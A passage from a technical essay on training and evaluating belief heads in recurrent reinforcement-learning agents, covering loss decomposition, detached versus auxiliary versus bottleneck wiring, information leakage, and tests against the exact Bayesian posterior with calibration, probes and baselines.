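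p(s | h) = Σ_history p(history | h) p(s | history)

The best prediction is an average of the exact posteriors for all the histories that lead to the same memory. It equals the exact posterior for each history if the network keeps every distinction that matters to the object's location. *Temporal Difference Variational Auto-Encoder* (2018) describes a learned code that meets this condition as a neural belief state.

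Suppose instead that the network's memory doesn't record whether the blue object was seen at square A or at the neighbouring square B. If both sightings are equally common and the other three objects are in the same places either way, the head should give 0.4625 to each square after the subgoal, whereas the exact posterior would give 0.925 to one of them. The head's report is less precise than the evidence allows, but it isn't biased, because the object is at A on about 46% of the occasions when the memory is in this state.

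The average loss over all histories therefore has three parts:

average loss = H(s | history) + I(s ; history | h) + average KL(p ‖ b)

H(s | history) is the uncertainty that would remain even with a perfect memory, which is 0.35 nats in the swap example. I(s ; history | h) is the information about the location that the history contains but the memory has lost, which is 0.64 nats if the memory confuses A with B. The last term is the head's error in reading the memory. A better head can reduce only this last term, but training can also reduce the second term if the gradient reaches the agent's network.

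*Learning Belief Representations for Imitation Learning in POMDPs* (2019) argues that the reward signal alone is generally too weak to produce a memory that captures the full posterior. Lambrechts and colleagues found that what the memory retains can also keep changing long after the agent has reached the optimal policy.

The policy's estimate is the hardest of the three to determine, because it may not exist as a probability. An agent that prefers the blue object should usually walk back to the old square whether the probability is 0.925 or 0.999, so reward does little to train the policy to distinguish the two values, whereas the belief loss trains the head to do so. The policy may also use a different record from the head, as in the example with two records, or a rule of thumb such as "return to the last sighting".

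*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) describes an agent designed with separate recurrent states for estimating where its partner is and for choosing actions. The state used for the estimate is trained with its own loss.

### Choosing the target

The true location is the easiest target to get from a simulator. If the rules of the environment are known and computing the exact posterior is feasible, the posterior can be the target instead. The loss is then −Σ_s p(s | history) log b(s | h).

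Training the head on the exact posterior instead of the true location doesn't change the best report. Over many episodes with the same history, the true locations occur with the posterior probabilities, so both targets give the same average loss and gradient. The head still learns p(s | h) and can't recover information the memory has lost.

Training the head on the exact posterior instead of true locations removes noise from the labels. In the swap example, the true location is usually the old square, but occasionally it is another square, and the head gets a large correction towards it. The exact posterior gives the same label in every episode, with 0.925 for the old square and 0.025 for each of the others. This should help most with rare events, for which a head trained on true locations may have too few examples to learn the right probability.

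The posterior often takes too much computation to calculate, and the derivation shows why researchers don't need to calculate it. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Stochastic Epidemic Models Using Final Outcome Data* (2026) uses the same step to infer an epidemic's parameters. The network trains on simulated pairs of parameters and outcomes, and its loss equals the average divergence of its estimate from the true posterior, plus a constant.

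A third option is to train on future observations, which requires no access to the true state. Guo, Azar and colleagues (*Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, 2018) trained recurrent networks to predict what the agent would see next, in some versions up to 30 steps ahead. They then trained a separate network to read the agent's true position from the memory, and stopped that network's gradient so that it couldn't change what the memory held.

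In a small gridworld, the reports followed the evidence closely. For an agent that moved at random and saw only its immediate surroundings, the report at first spread probability over many positions. It narrowed to three neighbouring states when the agent saw the top wall at step 32, and the uncertainty was gone about 20 steps later. In three-dimensional environments, however, the memory captured objects better when they had more effect on what the agent would see later. An object that the agent is unlikely to meet again may therefore be poorly represented, even if a researcher wants to ask about it.

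Other predictions can also help an agent remember information that its own reward might not train it to keep. In *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), heads on each agent's hidden state predict its teammates' movements and rewards, to help the agent remember information about them. The agents run without these heads after training.

None of these targets is the policy's own estimate, for which no simulator has labels.

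### One distribution per object, or one for all

The derivation for a single object also applies to each of five separate distributions. Each one has its lowest loss when it gives the correct probabilities for its own object (the marginal probabilities), but even correct marginals can be misleading when combined.

Suppose two objects occupy two of three cells. Cell 1 is occupied with probability 0.8, and the two objects are equally likely to be the one there. Each object is then in cell 1 with probability 0.4, and in each of the other cells with probability 0.3. The head's best guess for each object is cell 1, although they can't both be there. Herrmann and Levinstein list coherence among their requirements for a belief-like representation, along with accuracy, uniformity across subjects and use in guiding the output. The head's reports can each be correct and still fail the coherence requirement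 if we read them together as a description of the maze.

The swap example shows how much information the separate reports leave out. All four objects are in their old places with probability 0.9 + 0.1/24, or about 0.904, but multiplying the four separate reports gives 0.925⁴, or about 0.73. If we drew each object's location independently from its own report, about 26% of the arrangements would put two objects on the same square. The total loss is 1.40 nats for the four separate reports, compared with 0.62 for a single correct distribution over all the arrangements.

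Separate distributions for each object lose no information if the objects' locations are independent given what the agent has seen. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, prove that this independence can last even when the things being tracked influence each other. If two agents interact only through actions that the observer sees, and beliefs about them start out independent, those beliefs stay independent. An unseen swap breaks this independence because it moves several objects at once.

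A joint distribution over four objects on 121 squares would need about 204 million probabilities, but a network can produce it in steps using the chain rule:

p(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄ | h) = p(s₁ | h) p(s₂ | s₁, h) p(s₃ | s₁, s₂, h) p(s₄ | s₁, s₂, s₃, h)

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, did this for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Their belief network predicts a player's hand one card at a time, from oldest to newest, using the earlier predictions for each new one. It predicted the cards much better than a method based only on hints and card counts, but less accurately than the exact belief, especially late in the game. The Hanabi agents in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) use the same kind of belief network.

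*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an earlier Hanabi system that keeps a separate distribution for each card and repeatedly adjusts it for the cards that are probably in the other positions. This improves the probabilities for each card, but the system still doesn't record which combinations of cards are possible.

A joint head can only report links between objects that the memory contains. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on sequences produced by five independent processes. A joint belief would have needed 242 dimensions, but the networks used about 10, enough for five separate beliefs. When the processes were linked in ways that separate beliefs can't capture, the networks still learned separate beliefs first, even though this made them less accurate, and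 added dimensions later. If recurrent maze agents do the same, replacing five outputs with one joint output may not be enough to recover the links.

### Dependence on the training situations

The derivation averages only over situations that came up in training, so the head learns the probabilities that held there. If the trained agents were moved to mazes where swaps happen half the time, the correct probability for the old square after an unseen swap opportunity would fall to 0.625. The head would still report about 0.925, because nothing in the agent's memory has changed.

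The best report also depends on the agent's policy. The exact posterior for a given history is the same whatever policy produced it, but p(s | h) depends on how often the policy produces each of the histories that lead to h. If the agent that confuses squares A and B usually takes a route that leads to three times as many sightings at A as at B, the best report becomes 0.69 for A and 0.23 for B. A new route could make that report wrong even if the memory and the head stayed the same.

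Hu and colleagues saw this kind of problem in Hanabi. Their belief network learned from games in which everyone followed a fixed policy, and it is accurate only if the other player keeps to that policy. The average score was 24.48 out of 25 when one player used the beliefs to search for better moves, but 24.34 when both players searched, which left neither with a partner who played as in training. The network also failed to produce enough legal hands in 0.1% of games when the search played every imagined game to the end, compared with 0.0083% when it stopped after a fixed number of steps. Hu and colleagues suspect that the longer searches led to positions rare in training.

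For probes of language models, the failure can be much larger. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. When the set also included negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

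Recurrent agents may degrade more gently. Lambrechts and colleagues tested theirs with increasingly random actions. The hidden states contained less information about the exact posterior as the actions became more random, but they still contained some when the actions were completely random.

In their hand-built version of the Sally-Anne test, Rabinowitz and colleagues forced the agents along a set path instead of letting them choose their own moves. On such a path, the belief head may receive recurrent states that the agent's own behaviour would seldom have produced, and the training loss doesn't ensure that its reports from those states are reliable.

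## Deciding whether the head trains the agent and whether the policy reads the head

A researcher can connect the same belief head to an agent in three ways, which differ in whether the belief loss changes the agent's memory and whether the policy receives the reported belief. In the table below, θ stands for the weights of the shared network that produces h_t, and φ for the weights of the belief head. L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss, λ is the coefficient on the belief loss, and each arrow points from a cause to its effect.

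| Wiring | Causes and effects during a run | Loss that changes θ | Loss that changes φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detached head | history → h_t → action, and h_t → report | L_RL | L_belief |
| Auxiliary loss | history → h_t → action, and h_t → report | L_RL + λ L_belief | λ L_belief |
| Bottleneck | history → h_t → report → action | L_RL + λ L_belief | L_RL + λ L_belief |

A detached head and a head with an auxiliary loss work identically during a run, so we can't tell which one an agent has by inspecting the finished network. We need the training code or a good description of it. In the bottleneck row, we assume that the policy's gradient passes back through the report, though some designs block it there.

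### A detached head

A stop-gradient operation copies h_t to the head unchanged but blocks the head's gradient from reaching the agent. The head learns to read the memory without affecting the agent's training, so its reports can show what training on reward alone put into the memory. A probe fitted to the finished agent has the same advantage.

A head that trains alongside the agent has to decode a memory that keeps changing. *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* (2019), which decoded maps from the memories of agents in 3D environments, raises the possibility that a decoder can't keep up with the changes the policy gradient makes. Before measuring accuracy, it is therefore worth freezing the agent and training the head until its loss stops falling.

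Replacing the head's output with random numbers during a run would not change the agent's behavior, because the output does not feed into the policy.

The information behind a belief head's report can affect the agent's actions even if the report itself does not. Similarly, low air pressure moves a barometer's needle and helps bring a storm, but holding the needle still won't stop the storm. The comparison applies to a belief head only if the policy uses the same record that the head reads.

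### An auxiliary loss

Without the stop-gradient, the belief loss also changes the shared weights, and it can move them in a direction that reduces reward. Suppose that for one shared weight the gradient of L_RL is −0.2 and the gradient of L_belief is 0.1. If λ is 0.5, the total gradient is −0.15, and the weight moves in the direction that improves reward. If λ is 5, the total is 0.3, and the weight moves the other way.

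The belief loss can also teach the agent to remember things it needs but would not have learned to keep from reward alone. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained recurrent agents on a task in which a stream of binary digits forms a number. The agent picks about half of the digits, the environment draws the others at random, and the agent earns a reward only if the finished number is divisible by k. The agent therefore has to track the remainder.

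For k = 3, agents trained on reward alone reached 94% of the best possible success rate, and an auxiliary loss for predicting the remainder added only 3 percentage points. For k = 11, they reached 46%, and the auxiliary loss added 43 points. Allchin also measured how far a linear probe for the remainder beat the strategy of always guessing the most common one. For k = 11, this margin was only 31% as large in the reward-only agents as in those with the auxiliary loss. (In seven agents trained with such a loss, Allchin found that the policy did use the decoded state.)

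An auxiliary loss is therefore a good way to improve an agent's memory, but it makes it hard to tell what the agent would have remembered without the loss. In the remainder task, the digits seen so far fully determine the remainder, so Allchin's results also don't show how well an auxiliary loss teaches probabilities.

Some systems use a belief head only for this effect on the memory. *Multi-agent Cooperative Games Using Belief Map Assisted Training* (2024) is close to the 2018 design. It decodes each agent's hidden state into a map of the grid and uses the map's errors to help train the whole system. In a predator-prey game, the map has four yes-or-no entries for each square: whether anyone has observed it, and whether it contains a predator, a prey or an obstacle.

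In *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, the agents also send their hidden states to each other as messages, so training the heads changes what teammates receive. The system did 16% better on average than existing methods, but some of those methods also process observations differently, so the heads may not account for the whole improvement.

The 2018 agents almost certainly had an auxiliary loss of this kind. This is an inference from Rabinowitz and colleagues' wording, since they call the belief task auxiliary and mention no stopped gradient. The three weights they tried for the belief loss also support it. They trained with Adam, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so with a detached head, multiplying the loss by 0.5 or 5 would have had almost no effect. The weight matters mainly in the shared network, where the belief gradient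 competes with the reward gradient. This isn't proof, because they could have tried several weights even if the choice made little difference.

If the inference is right, the reports are "not causal" during a run, as the paper says, but the training that produced them affected the agent.

### A policy that acts on the belief

In a bottleneck, the policy receives the reported belief instead of h_t. The report is then a cause of the action, and its effect is much easier to test. To see what the agent would do if it believed the blue object was in another corner, a researcher can overwrite the reported probabilities without working out how h_t stores locations.

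In *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Xiao (2026) proposes a bottleneck for RWKV, a recurrent architecture. The policy and the value estimate receive only a pair (μ, Σ), in which μ should record what the agent believes and Σ how uncertain it is. Xiao tested the idea in a simplified network on a guessing task. Each episode has a hidden label, +1 or −1, and at every step the agent observes the label plus random noise. It can either guess, for a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, or wait for another observation, for a reward of −0.05. The noise level σ varies between episodes, and the agent doesn't know it.

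To see why the policy needs a measure of uncertainty, consider an agent that does know σ and starts out with even odds. After n observations with mean m, Bayes' rule gives

log-odds of the label +1 = 2nm / σ²

If three observations have a mean of 0.5, the probability of +1 is about 0.89 when σ is 1.2, but more than 0.9999 when σ is 0.5. So an agent that kept only the mean couldn't tell whether to guess or wait.

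The gains were small. When the test episodes were noisier than any in training, the average return was 0.650 with the (μ, Σ) pair and 0.643 for a recurrent agent without explicit uncertainty. At the training noise levels, the recurrent agent scored slightly higher, 0.924 against 0.919. Xiao used three random seeds, and returns varied more between seeds than between the two agents.

Putting a belief between the memory and the policy also doesn't guarantee that the numbers are correct probabilities. The main version of Xiao's agent learns only from reward, so its loss never compares μ and Σ with the exact posterior. To measure calibration, Xiao took each label's probability from the policy's scores for the two guesses, not from μ and Σ. In another version, an extra loss trained μ and Σ to match the posterior. This didn't make the agent act better on this task, and on the noisier episodes it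 lowered the return to 0.634 and made calibration slightly worse.

### What a strict bottleneck costs

A policy that sees only a stated belief will do worse whenever the belief leaves out something it needs. Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, measured this in language models playing games such as Wordle and Twenty Questions. At each step, the model writes its updated belief in words, then chooses an action from the instructions and that belief alone. Depending on the game, success was up to 58% lower than with the full history for DeepSeek R1, 50% lower for DeepSeek V3 and 17% lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that wrote beliefs but could also see the history generally did better than those that saw only the beliefs, which suggests that missing information caused the drop, not the writing itself.

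Lidayan and colleagues traced many failures to written beliefs in which the model omitted a clue or drew the wrong conclusion from it. The written belief is the model's only memory, so these errors carry over into later steps. Xiao's agent is less exposed to this problem because it also carries its recurrent state forward, which can correct an omission in the report at the next step. On a collaborative coding task, training that rewarded beliefs from which the model could reconstruct past information cut the gap to the full-history model from 21% to 8%.

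A bottleneck can also improve performance. Doering and colleagues compared two versions of their pedestrian observer that had the same belief and preference losses. The bottleneck version had to predict the destination from the predicted beliefs and preferences and a summary of the current path. The other version could use the network's internal summaries of past behaviour directly. When the pedestrians had combinations of false beliefs absent from training, the bottleneck version predicted 51.9% of destinations correctly from the full path, against 43.6% for the other.

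### Other routes to the history

Doering and colleagues' observer also receives a summary of the current path, so it can make predictions without using its predicted beliefs, and it seems to rely on them very little. Its predictions do change when those beliefs are edited, but when Doering and colleagues removed the belief part and retrained the network, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The belief head also got worse at detecting false beliefs as training went on, with its F1 score falling from a peak of 40.4% to 33.3%. Doering and colleagues attribute this to the growing influence of the destination loss.

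A diagram in which a belief network feeds a policy can be misleading in another way. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference*, trained agents that first have to work out which of many tasks they face. In one, a rolling ball has to discover the order in which it should visit the tiles of a 3 × 3 grid. A separate belief network learns to predict the correct order, and the policy receives its second-to-last layer, which contains more information than the final probabilities. During a run, the causes and effects are

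history → second-to-last layer → report, and second-to-last layer → action

Replacing the reported probabilities with random numbers would therefore leave the action unchanged, just as with a detached head. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar arrangement, in which the policy receives a representation that a single linear step turns into the prediction.

Humplik and colleagues also stop the policy's gradient from reaching the belief network, so the two losses don't interfere and don't have to be balanced by tuning. On the tile task, this design did better than an auxiliary loss on the policy's own network. But the policy often has its own LSTM, which gives it a second source of information about the history. If we edited the belief network's activations and the agent's behavior didn't change, the policy might be relying on its own memory instead.

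A bottleneck shows that the agent acts on the reported belief only if the policy receives the report itself and has no other source of the same information. The current observation is another source, though in the mazes it doesn't matter while the objects are out of view.

### Information hidden in the belief

Suppose we rebuilt the 2018 agent so that its policy received only the current observation and the five reported distributions. The agent would still need to remember walls it had passed. The distributions don't cover walls, but the network could learn to encode them there anyway. Whenever a wall blocks the left-hand route, it could move a probability of 0.001 from the blue object's old square to an empty corner. The reported probability for the old square would fall from 0.925 to 0.924, the belief loss would rise by only about 0.001 nats, and the policy could learn to treat the probability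 in the corner as a sign of a wall.

Something similar, called leakage, happens in concept bottleneck models, which score a set of named concepts and then predict a label from those scores. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", which helps it predict the label "male". As *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out, we can then no longer interpret the score as the probability that the concept is present.

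Leakage also makes edits harder to interpret. According to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), leakage makes models behave erratically under interventions, and correcting a concept by hand may make the final prediction worse because the correction contains only the intended information. In the rebuilt maze agent, overwriting the belief about the blue object would also erase the leaked information about the wall. The agent might then head for the right corner and walk into the wall on the way.

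One remedy is to round each concept score to a yes or no before predicting the label, as in models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. This leaves much less room for hidden information, but in a belief head it would also remove the difference between a probability of 0.6 and one of 0.925, and representing such differences is much of the reason for having a belief.

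We can also measure the leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines it for a single concept as the information that the predicted concept carries about the label beyond what the true concept carries. For the maze, we could train one classifier to predict the remembered walls from the reported beliefs and another to predict them from the exact posterior over the objects. If the first does better, the reports contain information about walls that a correct belief about the objects would not.

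Blocking the policy's gradient at the report removes the training pressure to hide messages there. But the memory used to produce the report then learns to keep only what helps locate the objects, so the policy needs another memory for the walls. This again gives the policy access to the history without going through the report.

### A belief about nothing in particular

Researchers sometimes call a distribution a belief even though no loss trains it to match any fact. In *When to Communicate*, Kaman (2026) trained teams of predators to find a prey on a grid while sharing messages. Each agent's belief head applies a single linear layer and a softmax over eight categories to the hidden state of the agent's LSTM. One agent communicates with another only if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their distributions at the previous step exceeds a threshold. On a 20 × 20 grid, the best threshold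 gave a 42% success rate, compared with 31% for a system that learns from reward when to communicate. The learned system did slightly better on a 10 × 10 grid.

None of the eight categories stands for a place, an object or anything else with a name. Reordering the categories in the same way for every agent would change neither the divergences nor the team's behaviour. A report of 0.9 for category 3 can't be right or wrong, and there is no exact posterior to compare it with. Two agents that have seen different things may well have different distributions, but we can't tell from the distributions what the agents disagree about.

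Kaman writes that the head has no loss of its own and learns through the policy loss, but the paper's equations don't show how. The policy and value heads take the hidden state directly, and the rule that compares the divergence with the threshold passes no gradient. Unless the code contains another connection, the head would keep its random starting weights, and its output would be a fixed random summary of the hidden state. Such a summary could still reveal that two agents' memories differ.

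Kaman also argues that the head improves what the agents represent, because on a second task the team earned more reward even though all agents communicated all the time. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the threshold has no effect on agents that always communicate, yet the average reward ranged from −238 to −218 across thresholds.

The 2018 belief head's reports are about named objects and squares but have no effect on what the agent does next. The distributions in Kaman's agents influence later actions by affecting who receives messages, but they aren't about anything we can name. To say that an agent acted on its belief about the blue object, we need both a distribution about the blue object and evidence that its content affected the action.

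### Choosing a wiring

| Wiring | What it costs | What it reveals about an existing agent | Which tests it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detached head or later probe | Little, but the reports can be no better than the agent's memory | What a head can decode from the memory, without changing the agent | Compare the reports with the exact posterior, then edit h_t to see whether the action follows |
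| Auxiliary loss | True locations throughout the agent's training, and a loss weight to tune | Nothing directly, because the loss changes the memory | Compare the reports with the exact posterior, edit h_t, and train a matching agent without the belief loss |
| Bottleneck | Retraining the policy, and lost reward if the belief omits something the agent needs | Nothing directly, because the new policy takes different inputs | Compare the reports with the exact posterior, overwrite them to see whether the action follows, and check for other routes and hidden information |

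## Checking the reports against the exact posterior

However an agent is wired, the first check on its reports is whether the probabilities are right given what the agent has seen. A researcher freezes the agent and the head, runs the agent on new mazes, and records every observation, action and report. The recorded observations and actions determine the exact posterior at each step, and the reports should match it.

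### Computing the posterior

In a small environment, a simulator can apply Bayes' rule to every possible world state. Sin and colleagues did this for their cup-guessing task and similar tasks. Before each step, the simulator works out which answers are still possible and compares them with the model's written belief. If the object could be under cup 2 or cup 4, a belief that lists only cup 4 is too narrow, and one that lists all the cups is too wide.

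In the 2018 mazes, the simulator often has to track only a few arrangements, because a swap only rearranges objects among the squares they already occupy. If the agent has seen all four objects before it reaches the subgoal, only 24 arrangements are possible afterwards. If a swap makes all 24 equally likely, the original arrangement has a probability of 0.9 + 0.1/24, and each of the others has a probability of 0.1/24. After each new observation, the researcher deletes the arrangements that the observation rules out and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

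For example, suppose the agent walks back and finds the blue object still in place. Six of the 24 arrangements keep the blue object where it was, and two of those also keep the green object where it was. The probability that the green object is still in place is therefore

(0.9 + 0.1 × 2/24) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 6/24) = 0.982

which is up from 0.925, although the agent hasn't looked at the green object's square.

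In larger or continuous environments, a particle filter can approximate the posterior with a large set of guesses about the world state, called particles. At each step, the filter draws particles in proportion to their weights, moves each one at random according to the transition rule, and sets its new weight to the likelihood of the latest observation. With 1,000 particles, the estimate of a true probability of 0.025 has a standard error of about 0.005, even before resampling adds noise. Mazes with exact observations are also difficult for a simple filter, because when the agent first sees the blue object, only about one particle in 121 has it on the right square, and the rest get a weight of zero. A better filter fixes the positions of the objects the agent has seen and draws random squares only for the others.

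### Divergence and calibration

The main score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the exact posterior and the report. It is large when the report gives very little probability to a place where the object may well be. For example, a head might always report 0.925 for the green object's old square after the subgoal, and 0.025 for each of the other three. If the agent comes back and finds the blue object in place, the divergence is only 0.04 nats. If it finds the pink object there instead, the correct probability for the green object's old square falls to 1/3, and the divergence is 1.39 nats.

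Part of the average divergence comes from information that the memory has lost, which no head can recover. The lowest average that any head reaches on the same frozen memory is therefore an upper bound on that part.

Calibration is easier to check because it requires only the true locations. A head is calibrated if the object is on the reported square 90% of the time when the head reports 0.9, and likewise for every other probability. Researchers usually sort the reports into bins by probability and compare each bin's average reported probability with how often the object was there. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of reports in each bin.

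This average can make a poorly calibrated belief head look good, because nearly all of the head's 122 probabilities per object are close to zero. For example, a head that always puts probability 1 on a single square and is right only half the time has an expected calibration error of about 0.008 over all 122 outcomes. The error is 0.5 if we include only the most probable square in each report.

A calibrated head can also be useless. In mazes where each object is equally likely to be on any square, a head that always reports 1/121 for each square, whatever the memory contains, is perfectly calibrated. Measuring its divergence from the exact posterior would reveal the problem.

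Steps from the same episode shouldn't count as independent evidence. If the objects swap unseen and the agent then wanders for 30 steps, a single swap produces 30 reports that look wrong, so error bars should come from resampling whole episodes.

### Splitting the results

If the object is in view on 90% of steps, a head with no error on those steps and a divergence of 1 nat on the rest averages only 0.1 nats. The average hides a failure on exactly the steps that need a belief. It is more informative to report divergence and calibration separately for each situation:

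| Situation | Exact posterior in the mazes | Likely cause of an error |
|---|---|---|
| The object is in view | All on its square | The network or head misreads the observation |
| The agent saw it earlier and hasn't reached the subgoal | All on the square where the agent saw it | The memory has lost the sighting |
| The agent has never seen it and hasn't reached the subgoal | Equal on all squares where it could still be | The memory doesn't record where the agent has looked |
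| The agent saw it earlier, but it may have moved since | Depends on the swap rule and what the agent has seen since | The network or head hasn't learned the rule, or doesn't connect one object's location with another's |

The third row assumes that the maze generator places objects evenly. The last row is worth splitting further by whether the agent has seen any of the other objects since the subgoal, because those sightings should change the report.

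### Why accuracy on the true location is a poor score

The simplest score is how often the head's most probable square is the object's true location. After an unseen swap, this score counts a correct report as a mistake. It also treats probabilities of 0.3 and 0.999 the same, as long as the square is right.

The best possible accuracy also varies with the situation. If the agent has never seen the blue object and 60 squares remain, even a guess based on the exact posterior is right only once in 60 tries. A head's accuracy is therefore meaningful only when compared with the exact posterior's accuracy on the same episodes. Over enough episodes, no head can beat the posterior without information the agent shouldn't have. If a head locates the blue object more than 92.5% of the time after possible unseen swaps, information about the true location is probably leaking into the agent's input.

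In practice, a probe's top choices can carry information about the answer even when its probabilities are bad. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) trained probes to predict answers to four-way multiple-choice questions from the activations of five vision-language models. All five probes were over 25 percentage points more accurate than the same probes trained on random answers, but three of them had a worse log loss than if they had simply reported how common each answer was.

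### Baselines

Even a report close to the exact posterior may owe little to what the agent learned to remember. Each of these baselines rules out a different simpler explanation:

| Baseline | What the head shows by beating it |
|---|---|
| A decoder that receives only the current observation | The reports depend on memory |
| A rule that reports the last place the agent saw the object | The reports reflect more than the last sighting |
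| The same decoder on an untrained recurrent network | Training made the memory more informative or easier to read |
| The same decoder trained on shuffled labels | The reports depend on this episode's history, not on which locations are common |

The last-seen rule is a fair baseline only if it reports sensible probabilities. In the 2018 mazes, it should report certainty before the subgoal and 0.925 afterwards, which is exactly right until the agent sees one of the objects again. The network can therefore do better than the rule only on later steps, such as those where the green object's probability should rise to 0.982 or fall to 1/3.

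An untrained recurrent network is a surprisingly strong baseline for decoding beliefs. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained networks to predict future reward in two tasks from earlier mouse experiments. They then fitted a linear readout of the exact belief over 25 states. The readout explained 61% of the belief's variance in one task and 67% in the other. For the same networks before training, it explained 38% and 41%, more than half as much.

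Random recurrent weights tend to send different histories to different hidden states, so a decoder can learn which belief goes with which hidden state even though the network never computed a belief. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) found that a decoder with three hidden layers could recover beliefs from untrained recurrent layers with low error.

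They therefore also tried the reverse and predicted the hidden state from the exact belief. This prediction fails if the hidden state contains details of the history that the belief leaves out. In an easy version of the tiger problem, the mean squared error for a standard trained agent's recurrent layer was 0.0003 when predicting the belief from the hidden state, but 0.25 in the other direction. For an agent trained to predict its next observation and reward, the errors in a small layer after the recurrent one were 0.003 and 0.03. However, the reverse test is stricter than necessary for a belief head. It is useful for a maze agent to remember walls, for example, but a belief about the objects could not predict that part of its memory.

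### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The simplest way to shuffle the labels is to give each episode the true locations from another episode. The head is then trained on realistic sequences of locations unrelated to what the agent saw. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels in this way for networks that track a changing state. On one task, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, where guessing would give 50%, while the real probes scored almost 100%. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels only among examples at the same position in a sequence, so each label stayed as common at each position as before. The equivalent in the maze is to shuffle labels only among steps in the same situation.

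Shuffling whole episodes doesn't measure how much a large head can learn by itself, because nothing the head memorises helps it predict shuffled labels on new episodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a control that does measure this. They probed ELMo, a language model, for each word's part of speech. As a control, they also probed for a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe that memorises the tags can also do well on new sentences. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

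| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest could learn nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

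Selectivity can also show an effect of training that accuracy doesn't. A linear probe's accuracy was 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained recurrent network, but its selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network. The probe apparently relied more on word identity when it was applied to the untrained network.

A comparable control for a belief head could assign a random location to each combination of the agent's square and the blue object's last-seen square, and keep those assignments fixed. A head that learns this mapping well could probably learn almost any function of what the agent remembers. But the result also depends on the memory. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a language model with random weights, accuracy fell substantially for all three probing methods, so the probes alone did not determine the score.

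### How large the head should be

Suppose an agent's memory records that it found the pink object on the blue object's old square, but the network doesn't compute what this implies about the green object. A large head could learn to do that calculation and correctly report a 1/3 probability that the green object is still on its old square. The agent might still treat the green object as almost certainly there. The report would match the exact posterior because the head did the calculation.

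In the extreme case, a memory could store every past observation, and a sufficiently powerful head could compute the whole Bayesian update from them. *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* raises this problem for one of its memory designs, which keeps a vector from every time step, and calls for a belief state that is more compact and easier to access. A head with its own recurrent state makes the problem worse, because it can track the objects even if the agent's memory keeps very little.

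It is therefore worth training several heads on the same frozen memory, from a linear one upwards, and comparing how far each diverges from the exact posterior. If the linear head does about as well as the largest, the memory contains the probabilities in a form that needs little further computation. If only the largest head does well, the memory contains the evidence, but we can't tell whether the agent or the head computed the probabilities from it.

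A small head has the opposite weakness, because it can miss information that the memory contains. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a linear probe's failure shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at that point in the network. Like the head's size, a penalty on large weights can affect which parts of the memory the head reads.

### Information about the belief during training

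Before the recent work on probes, three studies showed that recurrent memories can contain a good deal of belief-like information. Lambrechts and colleagues measured how this information changes as an agent learns, comparing five kinds of recurrent cell with four training runs each. Their agents used recurrent Q-learning, in which a network learns to predict each action's future reward from the history, and the agent usually picks the action with the highest prediction.

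In the T-Maze, an agent walks down a corridor and turns up or down at the end to find a treasure worth 4. Its first observation shows the correct turn, and every square in the corridor looks the same after that. The researchers computed the exact belief with Bayes' rule. In Mountain Hike, an agent has to reach a mountain top using only noisy readings of its altitude. The state is continuous, so they used a particle filter to approximate the belief. A harder version also hides which way the agent is facing.

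They didn't train a belief head. Instead, they estimated the mutual information I(h; b) between the hidden state h and the belief b, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A separate network T receives a hidden state and a belief, and training maximises

E_matched[T(h, b)] − log E_shuffled[exp T(h, b)]

The first average is over pairs from the same moment, and the second is over randomly matched pairs. In theory, this quantity cannot exceed the true mutual information, so its maximum serves as an estimate.

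Mutual information rose during training in both environments. In a T-Maze with a corridor of length 50, the best agents reached about 6.5 bits, close to the maximum of log₂ 102, or 6.67. With a corridor of length 100, they reached about 7.0 of a possible 7.66. No network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum return in either maze. Return and mutual information also rose together, as the correlations over all networks and stages of training show:

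| Environment | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
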